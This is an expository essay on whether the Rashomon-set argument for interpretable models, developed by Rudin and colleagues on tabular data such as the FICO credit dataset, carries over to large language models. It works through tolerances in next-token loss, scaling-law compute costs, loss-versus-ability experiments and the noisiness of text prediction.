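# Whether the Rashomon-set argument for interpretable models extends to large generative models

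## The argument, its premises and the question for language models

Some prediction tasks have many possible models of nearly equal accuracy. The Rashomon-set argument in machine learning is that, on such a task, at least one of the accurate models is probably simple enough for a person to understand. People may therefore not have to give up accuracy to get an understandable model, and it makes sense to look for one before settling for an opaque one. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, developed the argument with Lesia Semenova, Ronald Parr and other colleagues, mostly using data that would fit in a spreadsheet. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are very different from models of such data, and nobody can follow their computation from start to finish. Whether the argument applies to them depends on its premises, which are easiest to see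 on the kind of problem it was developed for.

### The credit-default example

In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released a dataset for a public competition. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes it as about 10,000 applications by homeowners for a line of credit, each with 23 features (columns of numbers) from the applicant's credit file. The task is to predict whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments at any point in the first two years.

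According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), the organisers told entrants to build a black box, meaning here a model too complicated for a person to follow, and to explain it afterwards. Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, entered a model that needed no such explanation. Their "two-layer additive risk model" sorts the features into themed groups, adds up points within each group, and combines the group scores into a risk of default. All the points are visible. For instance, an applicant whose "external risk estimate" is 33 gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points from that feature.

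Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report that the additive risk model classified 73.8% of held-out applications correctly, compared with 72.3% for boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) and 72.2% for an 8-layer neural network. They also fitted a single decision tree with seven leaves, and therefore only six yes-or-no tests, in 8.1 seconds. It reached about 72%.

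These numbers are enough to define the terms. A *model class* is the set of all models that a learning method may choose from, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, or all settings of the weights of one neural network. It can also be a very broad class that takes in trees, neural networks and the rest together. The *Rashomon set* is the part of the class whose loss (a number for how badly a model predicts) is close to the best. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, write it as

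R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + θ }

where F is the class, L(f) is the average loss of model f on the data, f\* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is the *tolerance*, the amount by which a model may fall short of the best and still count. Take the loss to be the share of applications that a model gets wrong, and take the best model that anyone fitted as a stand-in for f\*. The set then depends on θ like this:

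| Model | Test error | In the set at θ = 1 point? | In the set at θ = 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 26.2% | yes | yes |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features) | 26.9% | yes | yes |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 27.3% | no | yes |
| Boosted trees | 27.7% | no | yes |
| 8-layer neural network | 27.8% | no | yes |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 28.0% | no | yes |
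| Single tree with 7 leaves | about 28% | no | yes |
| Random forest (a vote among many trees) | 30.3% | no | no |

A tolerance of one percentage point admits two of the eight models, and a tolerance of two points admits all except the random forest. Whether the Rashomon set is large therefore depends on the tolerance, which a person has to choose. Two points is a defensible choice on this dataset because most of the accuracies have an uncertainty of two to three points across the ten test folds (different held-out portions of the data), so the order of the rows means little. The table follows the definition only loosely, since Semenova and colleagues measure loss on the training data over every model in the class, whereas the table shows the errors of eight fitted models on held-out data.

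The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the model class that lies inside the Rashomon set. If a class held a million trees and 2,000 of them came within the tolerance, the ratio would be 0.2%. For a finite class, the ratio can be found by counting models. For a continuous one, Semenova and colleagues divide the volume of the Rashomon set by the volume of the class. A larger class can contain more good models and still have a smaller ratio. If the class grew a hundredfold and the number of good models grew tenfold, the ratio would fall to a tenth of its earlier value. This matters for neural networks because their model classes are enormous.

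### Where the argument comes from

The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same incident (Breiman 2001, *Statistical Modeling*). In his easiest example, an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best regression equation that uses five. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and many of the resulting equations will typically fit within 1% of the best one but differ considerably in which variables matter. He saw the same thing when he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

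Breiman drew a pessimistic lesson about understanding. If dozens of equations fit equally well, then an analyst who reads a story about nature off one of them is probably fooling himself. He also believed that accuracy and simplicity pull against each other, a conflict he named the Occam dilemma. His evidence was a comparison of single decision trees with random forests. On a letter-recognition dataset the tree got 12.4% wrong and the forest 3.4%. (On a diabetes dataset, where neither method got its error below 24%, the two were about one point apart. That row of his results looks much more like the FICO table.)

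Rudin argues that Breiman's first observation undermines his second. If there are many good models, some of them should be simple, and the dilemma goes away. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that Breiman judged simple models by poor examples. His tree-building program, CART, picks its splits one at a time by rules of thumb, so it may miss a better tree of the same size. She also cites a published comment on his paper by Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac (now FICO), who had a transparent scorecard that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm, at least for data of that kind.

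### The premises

In her 2018 paper Rudin puts the argument in three sentences. The data permit a large set of reasonably accurate models; because the set is large, "it often contains at least one model that is interpretable"; and that model is then both interpretable and accurate. Her wording is cautious throughout ("often", "probably", "if this theory holds"). Drawn out with the help of the later papers, the argument has four premises:

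1. The task has a large Rashomon set.
2. Simple models lie all through the large class, so a large Rashomon set contains at least one of them.
3. A simple model is interpretable.
4. A model whose loss is within the tolerance is an adequate replacement for the best one.

The conclusion is that an interpretable replacement exists and is worth searching for.

The evidence on the size of the Rashomon set for the FICO data is indirect, because nobody has listed every good model in a class that broad. Mathematically unrelated methods reach about the same accuracy while relying on the features to different degrees. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose. Scrambling the share of available revolving credit that the applicant had already used raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but had no measurable effect on the additive risk model.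 A full list is possible for a few narrow classes. On COMPAS, a dataset about re-arrest, the program TreeFARMS produced the 1,365 best sparse decision trees. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova and co-authors attribute large Rashomon sets to randomness in the outcomes.

A large Rashomon set might contain no simple models, because they might all perform poorly, so the argument also needs its claim about how simple models are distributed. Rudin and colleagues assume that every model in the large class has a simple model within a fixed distance of it, which they call the simple class being a *cover* of the large one. From assumptions of this sort, Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove existence theorems, which give conditions under which a Rashomon set is certain or very likely to contain a simple model. The assumption is reasonable for decision trees, because a shallow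 tree can often come close to a deep one. For other models, whether it is reasonable depends on the two classes being compared.

Simplicity and interpretability are different properties, and the mathematics establishes only simplicity. A *simple model* is small by some formal measure, such as the number of leaves or nonzero weights. An *interpretable model* is one whose own computation a person can follow and check. The difference is easy to miss in the FICO data because every feature means something to a loan officer, so a short rule about the number of credit inquiries in the last six months is also easy to understand. Rudin says that interpretability has to be defined separately for each domain. She argues that sparsity helps with structured data because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, but that sparsity among pixels makes no sense for images.

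The remaining premise is that a model with nearly the same loss is an adequate replacement. A lender wants to sort applicants into those who will repay and those who won't, and the loss measures roughly how well a model does this. Even here the equivalence holds only on average. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) cites a finding by Marx and colleagues that more than 10% of individuals get a different classification depending on which of the good models is used. This can be tolerable in the credit case, since there was no more reason to trust one model in the set about those people than another. It is harder to justify when people use a model for many purposes and the loss measures performance on only some of them.

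If a premise fails for some task, the argument doesn't support its conclusion there, but the conclusion may still be true. The argument is useful before anyone has built a readable model. Nobody needs it any more for the FICO data, because someone has already built the seven-leaf tree. Finding the best sparse model is a hard computational problem, often much harder than fitting a black box, and Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods first. If the methods all perform about the same, the Rashomon set may well be large, and the search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

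Another possible explanation for the FICO result is that credit default is simple. Logistic regression, which uses a single weighted sum, already gets 73.1%. Perhaps such a sum captures most of the information about default in the 23 features, in which case a small model does well because there is little else to find. Rudin considers the idea that nature is full of simple truths but doesn't rely on it, arguing instead from the number of good models. The FICO table can't separate the two explanations, because both predict its results. On a plainly complicated task, the appeal to simple truths is unavailable, leaving only the Rashomon-set argument.

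### What a language model does

Predicting text is a task of that sort. A *language model* is a program that takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next *token*, which may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. This task is called *next-token prediction*. After "The bank turned down her loan", a decent model gives "application" a high probability, "request" and a full stop some probability, and "giraffe" almost none. To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs again.

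Developers train such a model by running it over an enormous amount of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to label it. The usual score is the *next-token loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. If the text continues with "application" and the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is about 0.69. If the model gave it 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. A model counts as large when it has billions of weights. Companies usually train it further on example answers and human feedback before releasing it as a chatbot, but nearly everything it can do starts from next-token prediction.

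All four premises look different for a language model than for the credit table. The FICO input has 23 columns, each with a name and a fixed meaning. In a language model's input, position 500 may hold a verb in one document and a bracket from a computer program in the next, so even a short rule about position 500 would tell a reader nothing. The FICO output is a single yes or no, whereas a language model spreads probability over tens of thousands of tokens or more at every position. The language model's loss measures next-token prediction, which is only a stand-in for what people want, such as translation, working code or an answer to a question about their lease. Two models with the same average loss might differ in how well they do any of these tasks.

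The amount of data also differs, which matters because Rudin's 2018 version of the argument derives a large Rashomon set from the fact that finite data can't single out one best model. The FICO dataset has about 10,000 rows, while developers train language models on trillions of tokens. Parikh separates the causes of the Rashomon effect by whether more data would remove them. Ambiguity from small or noisy samples shrinks as the data grow, but ambiguity from the shape of the optimisation problem (many separate minima of similar depth, as in neural networks) remains. A language model could therefore still have a huge Rashomon set, but for different reasons than in credit scoring, and it isn't obvious that such a set would contain any simple models.

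It is also unclear what a "simple" language model would be. In her 2025 essay, Rudin describes her simple models as small enough to fit on an index card or a piece of paper. An index card has room for a seven-leaf tree but not for the vocabulary of English, let alone the facts and idioms needed to guess the next word of an encyclopedia article. Extending the argument therefore requires naming some other simple class and showing that it comes close to the large one.

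### How far its authors take it

Rudin and her colleagues don't claim that the argument covers language models. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, they limit their proposals, "particularly for tabular data problems" with noisy outcomes. When they discuss which algorithm to use, they treat text and images separately, as data for which specialised neural networks are the clear current choice. They also say that Rashomon sets are extremely small when a complicated function generates the labels with no randomness. In her 2025 essay, Rudin counts natural language processing and computer vision among the non-noisy problems, and says the Rashomon effect may not exist to the same extent for these.

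Her ambitions for interpretable models go beyond tables. In 2018 she described image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, and reported that they were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. She based that claim on networks that people had built and tested, rather than inferring it from the number of good image classifiers. On language she has been more tentative. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes* (2023), she said that models like ChatGPT are very difficult to understand, that people were working on interpretable models for language, and that ChatGPT had convinced her that interpretability is worth having even for low-stakes uses. These remarks explain why one would want an interpretable language model, but they don't show that one exists at the same level of performance. So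 if the argument fails when extended to text, the original claim about noisy tables is unaffected.

Work on language models has begun to use the term "Rashomon set", but for a different purpose. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents the set as a problem for explaining trained networks, because even a faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set, and a second training run could produce an equally good model that works differently inside. The paper proposes fixing a library of concepts before training and forcing every model to compute its output through them. This is a way to build an interpretable model, and it does not depend on inferring from the number of good models that an interpretable one exists.

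## What counts as near-optimal when the loss is measured per token

On the credit data, a tolerance of one percentage point means that a model in the Rashomon set makes at most 100 more mistakes per 10,000 applications than the best model, and a lender can decide whether that difference matters.

The next-token loss is harder to interpret. A gap of 0.01 nats per token means that the worse model assigns the actual next tokens about 1% less probability, as a geometric average (e^−0.01 ≈ 0.99), not that it makes 1% more mistakes. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a loss gap as the extra information per token that the worse model needs to encode a text. Over 1,000 tokens, a gap of 0.01 adds up to 10 nats, so the worse model assigns the whole passage a probability about 22,000 times lower.

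*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that retraining one small model from different random starts changed its loss by roughly 0.006 nats, so a tolerance of 0.01 nats is only a little above the noise. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) compares a model of 180 million weights with one of 650 million and finds losses of 3.132 and 2.793, a gap of 0.339 nats, with the larger model "substantially more capable". A tolerance of 0.34 nats would therefore admit the smaller model, even though it has just over a quarter of the weights and is clearly less capable. The examples below use a tolerance of 0.01 nats.

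### Fitting log loss to the theorems

The existence theorems of Semenova, Rudin and Parr assume that the loss has a fixed upper limit. A loss that counts wrong answers meets this condition because it is at most 1 per case. The next-token loss, −ln(p), has no maximum. It is 6.9 when the model gives the actual token a probability of one in a thousand, 20.7 at one in a billion, and infinite at zero. The limit matters because the theorems use the average loss on a sample to draw conclusions about the average loss on new data. If the loss on a rare token can be arbitrarily large, we can learn little about the true average from a sample that happens to lack that token.

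There is a cheap repair. Take any model and mix in 1% of a uniform guess over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens:

q = 0.99 p + 0.01 / 50,000

The mixture gives every token a probability of at least 0.0000002, so the loss on any token can't exceed −ln(0.0000002) ≈ 15.4 nats. In the worst case, it multiplies the probability of the actual token by 0.99, which adds only −ln(0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats to the loss.

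That is the whole tolerance, so a smaller share of uniform guessing might be wiser. A share of 0.1% adds at most 0.001 nats to the loss and raises the cap only to 17.7. The usual bounds on sampling error grow in proportion to the cap, so the number of independent examples needed for the same bound grows with its square. A cap of 15.4 needs about 240 times as many as a cap of 1, which developers of language models can usually supply.

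The theorems also use a *Lipschitz condition*, which limits the change in loss to a fixed multiple of the change in a model's prediction. Whether this is reasonable depends on what counts as the prediction. If it is the log-probability of the actual token, the loss is its negative, so the multiple is 1. If it is the probability p itself, no finite multiple works, because the loss changes faster and faster as p approaches zero. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.4999 raises the loss by 0.0002, but lowering it by the same amount from 0.000101 to 0.000001 raises the loss by 4.6. The 1% mixture makes the multiple finite, but it is still about five million. For this condition to guarantee a loss gap of at most 0.01 nats, a simple model would have to match the large model's probabilities to within two billionths.

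"Close to the large model" has to mean close in log-probability. This is demanding because the simple model must get the ratios right even for unlikely tokens. If the large model gives "giraffe" a probability of one in ten thousand and the simple model gives it one in a million, the error is tiny in probability but 4.6 in log-probability.

### What a gap costs in compute

Another way to judge a gap is to ask how much more computing the better model would have needed. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that answers this. The usual form is

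L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. As *Fast and Simplex* (2025) explains the terms, E is the irreducible loss, often equated with the entropy of text itself; the second term is the shortfall of a model with only N weights; and the third comes from training on a finite sample. The standard reference is still the Chinchilla fit, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. *Predict before you train* (2026), which carries the formula over to particle physics, quotes its exponents as α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives E = 1.69.

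Training compute C is roughly proportional to N × D. If developers always split it in the best way between weights and tokens, the two shrinking terms fall in step, and their sum falls as C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β). *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) derives this relation for a formula of the same shape. The Chinchilla exponents give γ ≈ 0.154. Write R for the better model's loss above E, and g for the gap. Then the better model took

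((R + g) / R)^(1/γ) = (1 + g/R)^6.5

times the compute of the worse one, assuming that developers trained both efficiently.

On this fit, a large model with a loss of 1.94 (R = 0.25) needs about 8,000 times the compute of a small model with a loss of 2.69 (R = 1.00).

| Gap in nats per token | Extra compute at loss 2.69 | Extra compute at loss 1.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 times as much in total | about 9 times as much in total |

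The same gap therefore costs more as models improve, and a tolerance fixed in nats quietly becomes a more generous one. One could fix it in compute instead. A tolerance of 10% extra compute corresponds to 0.015 nats for the small model but only 0.004 for the large one, which is less than the random variation in the small retraining experiment. (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses similar terms for the price of its concept layer, which it describes as a small, fixed scaling offset.)

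The percentages are rough. If the irreducible loss were 1.79 rather than 1.69, the 29% would become 52%. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* refits the published curve for GPT-4 and gets a compute exponent of 0.067 without an irreducible term and nearly double that, 0.120, with one. The trend is much more reliable than the percentages, since under any formula of this shape, a fixed gap takes more compute to close as the loss approaches its floor.

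### What an average hides

Expressing a loss gap in nats or compute doesn't show which tokens account for it. Suppose a fact determines one token in every ten million. A model that has the fact predicts that token with near certainty, while a model without it gives the token a probability of about 1 in 22,000, which adds about 10 nats to the loss there. The missing fact therefore adds 10 / 10,000,000, or one millionth of a nat, to the average loss. With a tolerance of 0.01 nats, a model could lack 10,000 such facts and still count as near-optimal.

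These facts need not be obscure, since a fact that comes up once in ten million tokens comes up 100,000 times in a trillion tokens of training text. The tolerance covers a million facts that are a hundred times rarer, each of which would still appear 1,000 times in that text.

The arithmetic shows what the tolerance allows, though real models don't lose facts while staying the same everywhere else. Some evidence suggests that differences between models are concentrated among rare items. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tests language models on words sorted by how often they occur in the training text. The gap between the best and worst models was up to 3.8 times as large on the rarest words as on the most frequent. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey work on rare knowledge and conclude that failures there persist while average performance improves,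 and that common evaluation practices obscure them. This is the main concern for a model small enough to read, because a few general rules might achieve most of the average performance while leaving out the facts.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Experiments have directly separated loss from ability. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained networks in which each layer holds many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The total number of weights can therefore vary separately from the computation spent on a token. They used 8 to 256 experts per layer, sent each token to between 2 and 16 of them, and trained every model on the same 125 billion tokens.

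The error rate followed the pretraining loss closely on trivia questions and on choosing the sensible ending of a story, but not on grade-school mathematics. Among models with identical training loss, those that used more experts per token solved more of the mathematics problems. Adding experts while holding everything else fixed kept lowering the pretraining loss, but past a certain point it made the models worse at mathematics. Neither further training with rewards for correct answers nor extra computation when answering changed this pattern.

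Lower loss can also go with a worse result after later training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model on 210 billion tokens, changing only the weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. They then fine-tuned each copy (trained it further on a narrower dataset) for six kinds of reasoning task. Three of the copies compare like this:

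| Weight decay | Pretraining loss | Gap to the best | Benchmark accuracy before fine-tuning | Reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 0 | 61% | lowest of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 0.0120 | 60% | best |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 0.0976 | 56% | better than with 0.1 |

A tolerance of 0.01 nats would have excluded both copies that turned out better. Before fine-tuning, lower loss had gone with better benchmark scores. The group contained only four models, and Han and colleagues warn that results may differ above 4 billion weights or with longer training, where a clearly lower loss could outweigh the benefit.

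Validation loss is a good guide to benchmark results among models with similar architectures. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, and finds that all of them fall on a single curve when it plots benchmark results against validation loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports much the same for most data points from the LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion weights. But the Rashomon-set argument depends on loss being a good guide across very different architectures, because the simple model would be unlikely to share the large model's architecture. The experiments that change the architecture are therefore more relevant, and in those experiments loss is not a good guide to benchmark results.

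The mismatch between loss and ability can also favour simpler models. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) studied *looped* models, which run the same few layers repeatedly instead of giving each layer its own weights. When adding up to 32 three-digit numbers, a single layer run twelve times was right at least 99.6% of the time, while an ordinary twelve-layer network, with twelve times the weights, was right every time. They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens, comparing a 24-layer model with looped models of the same effective depth. The looped models predicted text worse and remembered fewer facts, but came close to the ordinary model on reasoning and sometimes beat it. *CHASE* (2026) finds a similar mismatch between loss and benchmark averages in newer looped models. Having fewer weights doesn't in itself make a looped model easier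 to interpret, but the model is simpler by a formal measure, and a strict tolerance on next-token loss could exclude it even for someone who only wanted the reasoning.

### Long outputs and later training

Most people use a language model to write, but the loss measures how well it predicts each token of text that people wrote, given the actual earlier tokens. When the model writes, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including the bad ones.

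Suppose one model puts 0.1% of its probability at each step on tokens that would ruin an answer, and another puts 0.05% there. If they are otherwise alike, their losses differ by about 0.0005 nats per token, a twentieth of the tolerance. Over a 1,000-token answer, the first avoids every ruinous token 37% of the time and the second 61%. This comparison assumes that neither model can recover from such a token, and models that can correct their mistakes would differ less.

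The 1% uniform mixture that repairs log loss is another example. It changes nothing if a program always picks the most likely token, because it adds the same amount to every token's probability. But if the program samples tokens according to their probabilities, about ten in every thousand will be noise. So the same gap of at most 0.01 nats is either harmless or ruinous, depending on how people run the model.

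The later training that turns a model into a chatbot replaces the pretraining loss with other objectives, such as human preferences between answers or rewards for passing a software test or solving a problem. Developers may let the original loss rise during this training. The pretraining loss also doesn't capture how well a model responds to such training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that after training to follow instructions, a 1-billion-weight model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the same model stopped at 2.3 trillion.

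In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the usual training method with one that seeks weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Among 60-million-weight models matched for pretraining loss, those trained with the second method consistently forgot less during fine-tuning. In a separate comparison, they matched models for training tokens and taught them to predict computer code equally well. Loss on the original text rose by 0.5 for the model trained the usual way and by 0.1 for the other.

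Semenova and colleagues define the Rashomon set over functions, meaning what a model outputs for each input, so two settings of the weights that give the same outputs count as one model. This is a difficulty for the definition because the effect of further training depends on the weights. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fill in hidden words of artificial text, for which they could calculate the true probabilities. Networks that had nearly reached the lowest possible loss, and so gave nearly the same outputs, still differed in how well they did on new tasks, with larger networks doing better than smaller ones. Lowering the Rashomon set's tolerance to zero therefore wouldn't have removed the difference.

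### Which loss to use

One reply is to compare finished models. Once a chatbot is in use, it no longer matters how well it would have responded to more training, so an interpretable replacement only has to match its current performance. The loss could then be the share of tasks a model fails. This share lies between 0 and 1, so the loss is bounded, as the theorems assume, and the tolerance is easy to understand. However, it covers only the tasks somebody has tested, and anyone arguing from pretraining experiments would have to show that the result still holds after the later stages of training.

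The definition of the Rashomon set also lets a defender of the argument use several losses at once. The set would then contain the models that come within a chosen tolerance of the best on every one, such as next-token loss, loss on mathematics and loss on rare facts. Each added requirement can only remove models. Suppose one model in a thousand passes each of ten tests. The ratio stays at one in a thousand if the same models pass all ten, but falls to one in 10^30 if the tests are independent. The single curve in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* suggests that conventional models are closer to the first case.

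The set could even be empty. In experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, the settings that were best for trivia were sometimes not the best for mathematics, so there may be no single model that comes close to the best score on both. A safer rule is to measure every tolerance from one existing model, which then belongs to its own set by definition. However, the only member this guarantees is the large opaque model itself.

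A stricter tolerance makes it more believable that any model in the set is an adequate replacement, but it has the same drawback of making it less believable that the set is large enough to contain a simple one. For a model to lose no more than 100 of the facts in the earlier example, θ would have to be 0.0001 nats. Retraining a small model from a new random start changed its loss by about sixty times that amount, so even a retrained version of the best model would often fall outside the set.

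## Whether predicting text is noisy in the sense the argument needs

A strict tolerance leaves room for a simple model only if very many models perform almost equally well. For tabular data, the main reason to expect so many is noise. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen, Parr and Rudin trace four steps from random outcomes to simple models that predict well:

1. *Label noise*, the randomness in an outcome that remains even for someone who knows the input, raises the variance of the loss.
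2. Higher variance widens the gap between a model's results on its training data and its results on new data.
3. An analyst notices the gap and moves to a simpler model class.
4. The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, so a larger share of its models are good, and some even simpler model may be among them.

### From noise to a simpler class

Noise that affects every case alike can raise the variance of a model's loss as well as its average. Suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong, and each label is then flipped with a probability of 20%. The model is now wrong on 26% of cases: 8% where it was wrong and the label stayed the same, and 18% where it was right and the label flipped. The *0-1 loss* is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Its variance is L(1 − L), where L is the average loss, so it rises here from 0.09 to 0.192. Semenova and co-authors prove that the variance keeps rising as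 the flip probability approaches one half. They prove similar results for noise that is heavier in some groups than in others, and cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy.

Their bound connects this variance to overfitting. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in the Rashomon set satisfies

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2 / 3n) ln(|R| / δ) + √( (2σ² / n) ln(|R| / δ) )

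where L(f) is the error on new data, L̂(f) the error on n training examples, |R| the number of models in the set, and σ² the largest loss variance among them. Take 10,000 examples, a million models and δ = 0.05. Raising σ² from 0.09 to 0.192 then raises the largest gap that the bound allows from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points. Nobody can calculate the bound for a real dataset, because it depends on the whole population and not only on the sample. It supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

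The third step is a decision by a person, which the researchers imitated by letting cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the data) choose the depth of CART trees on four datasets. As they added noise, the chosen depth fell. The argument is mostly complete at this step, because the analyst already has a simpler model that does at least as well on new data as the complicated one. As Rudin and colleagues write, "Even stopping the path here, we arrive at simpler functions."

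The fourth step comes down to counting. With 16 yes-or-no features, there are 66 possible trees of depth 1 or less, 61,506 of depth 2 or less, and about 41 billion of depth 3 or less. Good trees multiply too, but more slowly. Proposition 6 proves that the Rashomon ratio is smaller at depth d + 1 than at depth d, for trees with every branch grown to full depth, on these assumptions:

- All features are yes-or-no, and there are fewer than 2^(2^d) of them.
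- Every leaf of every tree in the Rashomon set classifies at least θn more training cases correctly than incorrectly.
- At least d of the features are "bad", meaning that the best tree using only those features falls outside the Rashomon set.

The paper describes the last two assumptions as typically satisfied in practice, but the one about leaves limits the size of the tree. A tree with error L̂ classifies n(1 − 2L̂) more cases correctly than incorrectly. This surplus is divided among its leaves, so the tree can have at most (1 − 2L̂)/θ of them. With an error of 28%, as on the credit data, and a tolerance of 5 points, that allows eight leaves, or a depth of 3. Evidence for deeper trees at that tolerance has to come from experiments.

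### Counting good models as noise increases

Semenova and co-authors used TreeFARMS to count the good trees on 14 datasets, raising the maximum depth from 1 to 7 with a tolerance of 5 points. They ran a similar experiment on six datasets with linear models that had one to four nonzero coefficients, using a tolerance of 3 points. For the linear models, they counted distinct patterns of predictions because infinitely many coefficient settings can classify every case the same way. In both experiments, the ratio fell as the class became more complex.

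They also tested the effect of noise directly. On 12 datasets, they flipped up to 25% of the labels (fewer where the best tree was already within 25 points of chance), drew 25 random versions at each noise level, and counted the good sparse trees of depth 4 in each. On average, the number of good trees and the number of distinct prediction patterns both rose with noise. Since the class of trees stayed the same, its Rashomon ratio rose too. This is good evidence that noise enlarges the Rashomon set for small trees, because nothing else about the data changed.

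*Pattern diversity* is the average share of cases on which two of the good models' distinct prediction patterns disagree. It also tended to rise with noise on most of the datasets, but stayed about the same on the credit data and one other dataset, perhaps because these were already very noisy. The paper proves an upper limit on diversity that depends on the best model's error. With a tolerance of 3 points, the limit is 0.21 when the best model gets 5% of cases wrong and 0.49 when it gets 28% wrong.

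Semenova and co-authors give no lower bound on diversity, and they say that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets is supported more by experiments than by theorems. Nearly all their results use the 0-1 loss. They extend some of them to squared error in linear regression, but how to extend them to other classification losses is "not yet fully clear". With an exponential loss, for example, a single badly misclassified case could determine which models count as near-optimal. The next-token loss is unbounded, like the exponential loss, so the paper leaves the case of language models open.

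### Two meanings of "noisy"

Rudin calls a problem non-noisy when the input determines the outcome, and she counts language and vision among such problems. For example, a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. In a noisy problem, the outcome is random given the input. Her example is her own work, from 2007 onwards, on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, where boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression.

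Rudin's division suits many language tasks. A review that praises a film is positive, and a sum has one answer. By the same definition, though, predicting the next token is noisy. After "She ordered a cup of", a writer may continue with "tea" or "coffee", and the earlier text often doesn't settle which. Her classification makes sense if she has in mind the tasks people give language models rather than the objective developers train them on.

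The four steps apply to whichever loss the analyst is trying to reduce, so for pretraining the relevant noise is in the next token. The analyst could get a clearer tolerance by measuring the share of tasks that a finished model fails, but this would remove much of the noise, because a mathematics problem with one right answer has no random label. A defender of the argument therefore can't combine the noise of the pretraining loss with the clearer tolerance of the task failure rate.

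A lack of noise doesn't by itself rule out a large Rashomon set. Rudin and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It has almost no label noise, and nearly any method does well on it because the digits look so different from one another. The difference between a good continuation of a legal contract and a slightly worse one is unlikely to be as clear.

### How random the next token is

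Researchers can observe noise in credit data directly when two applicants with identical entries have different outcomes. This is rarely possible with text, because a given 500-token passage almost never appears twice with different continuations, so they have to use models to estimate the irreducible loss.

The Chinchilla scaling law estimates the irreducible loss of text prediction at 1.69 nats per token. An ideal model with that loss would assign the actual tokens a geometric mean probability of about 18%. A yes-or-no outcome has at most 0.69 nats of uncertainty, when both outcomes are equally likely, so by this measure a token is on average harder to predict than any loan default. But the 1.69 figure is extrapolated from models with a higher loss.

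A model's measured loss gives only an upper limit on the randomness of text, because it also includes the model's own shortcomings. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured 2.56 nats per token with a 70-billion-weight model on 925 short stories from Reddit. The loss was lower for children's stories and higher for modern poetry. English has no single irreducible loss, and a model's average loss depends on the mixture of texts.

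Some of this uncertainty comes from missing context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, gave four models increasingly long stretches of text and measured their loss in predicting what came next. On web pages and Wikipedia, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, although Claude Shannon's early experiments with human guessers had suggested a plateau at around 100. The loss on poetry did seem to level off. Much of what looks random after one paragraph is therefore predictable given the whole document.

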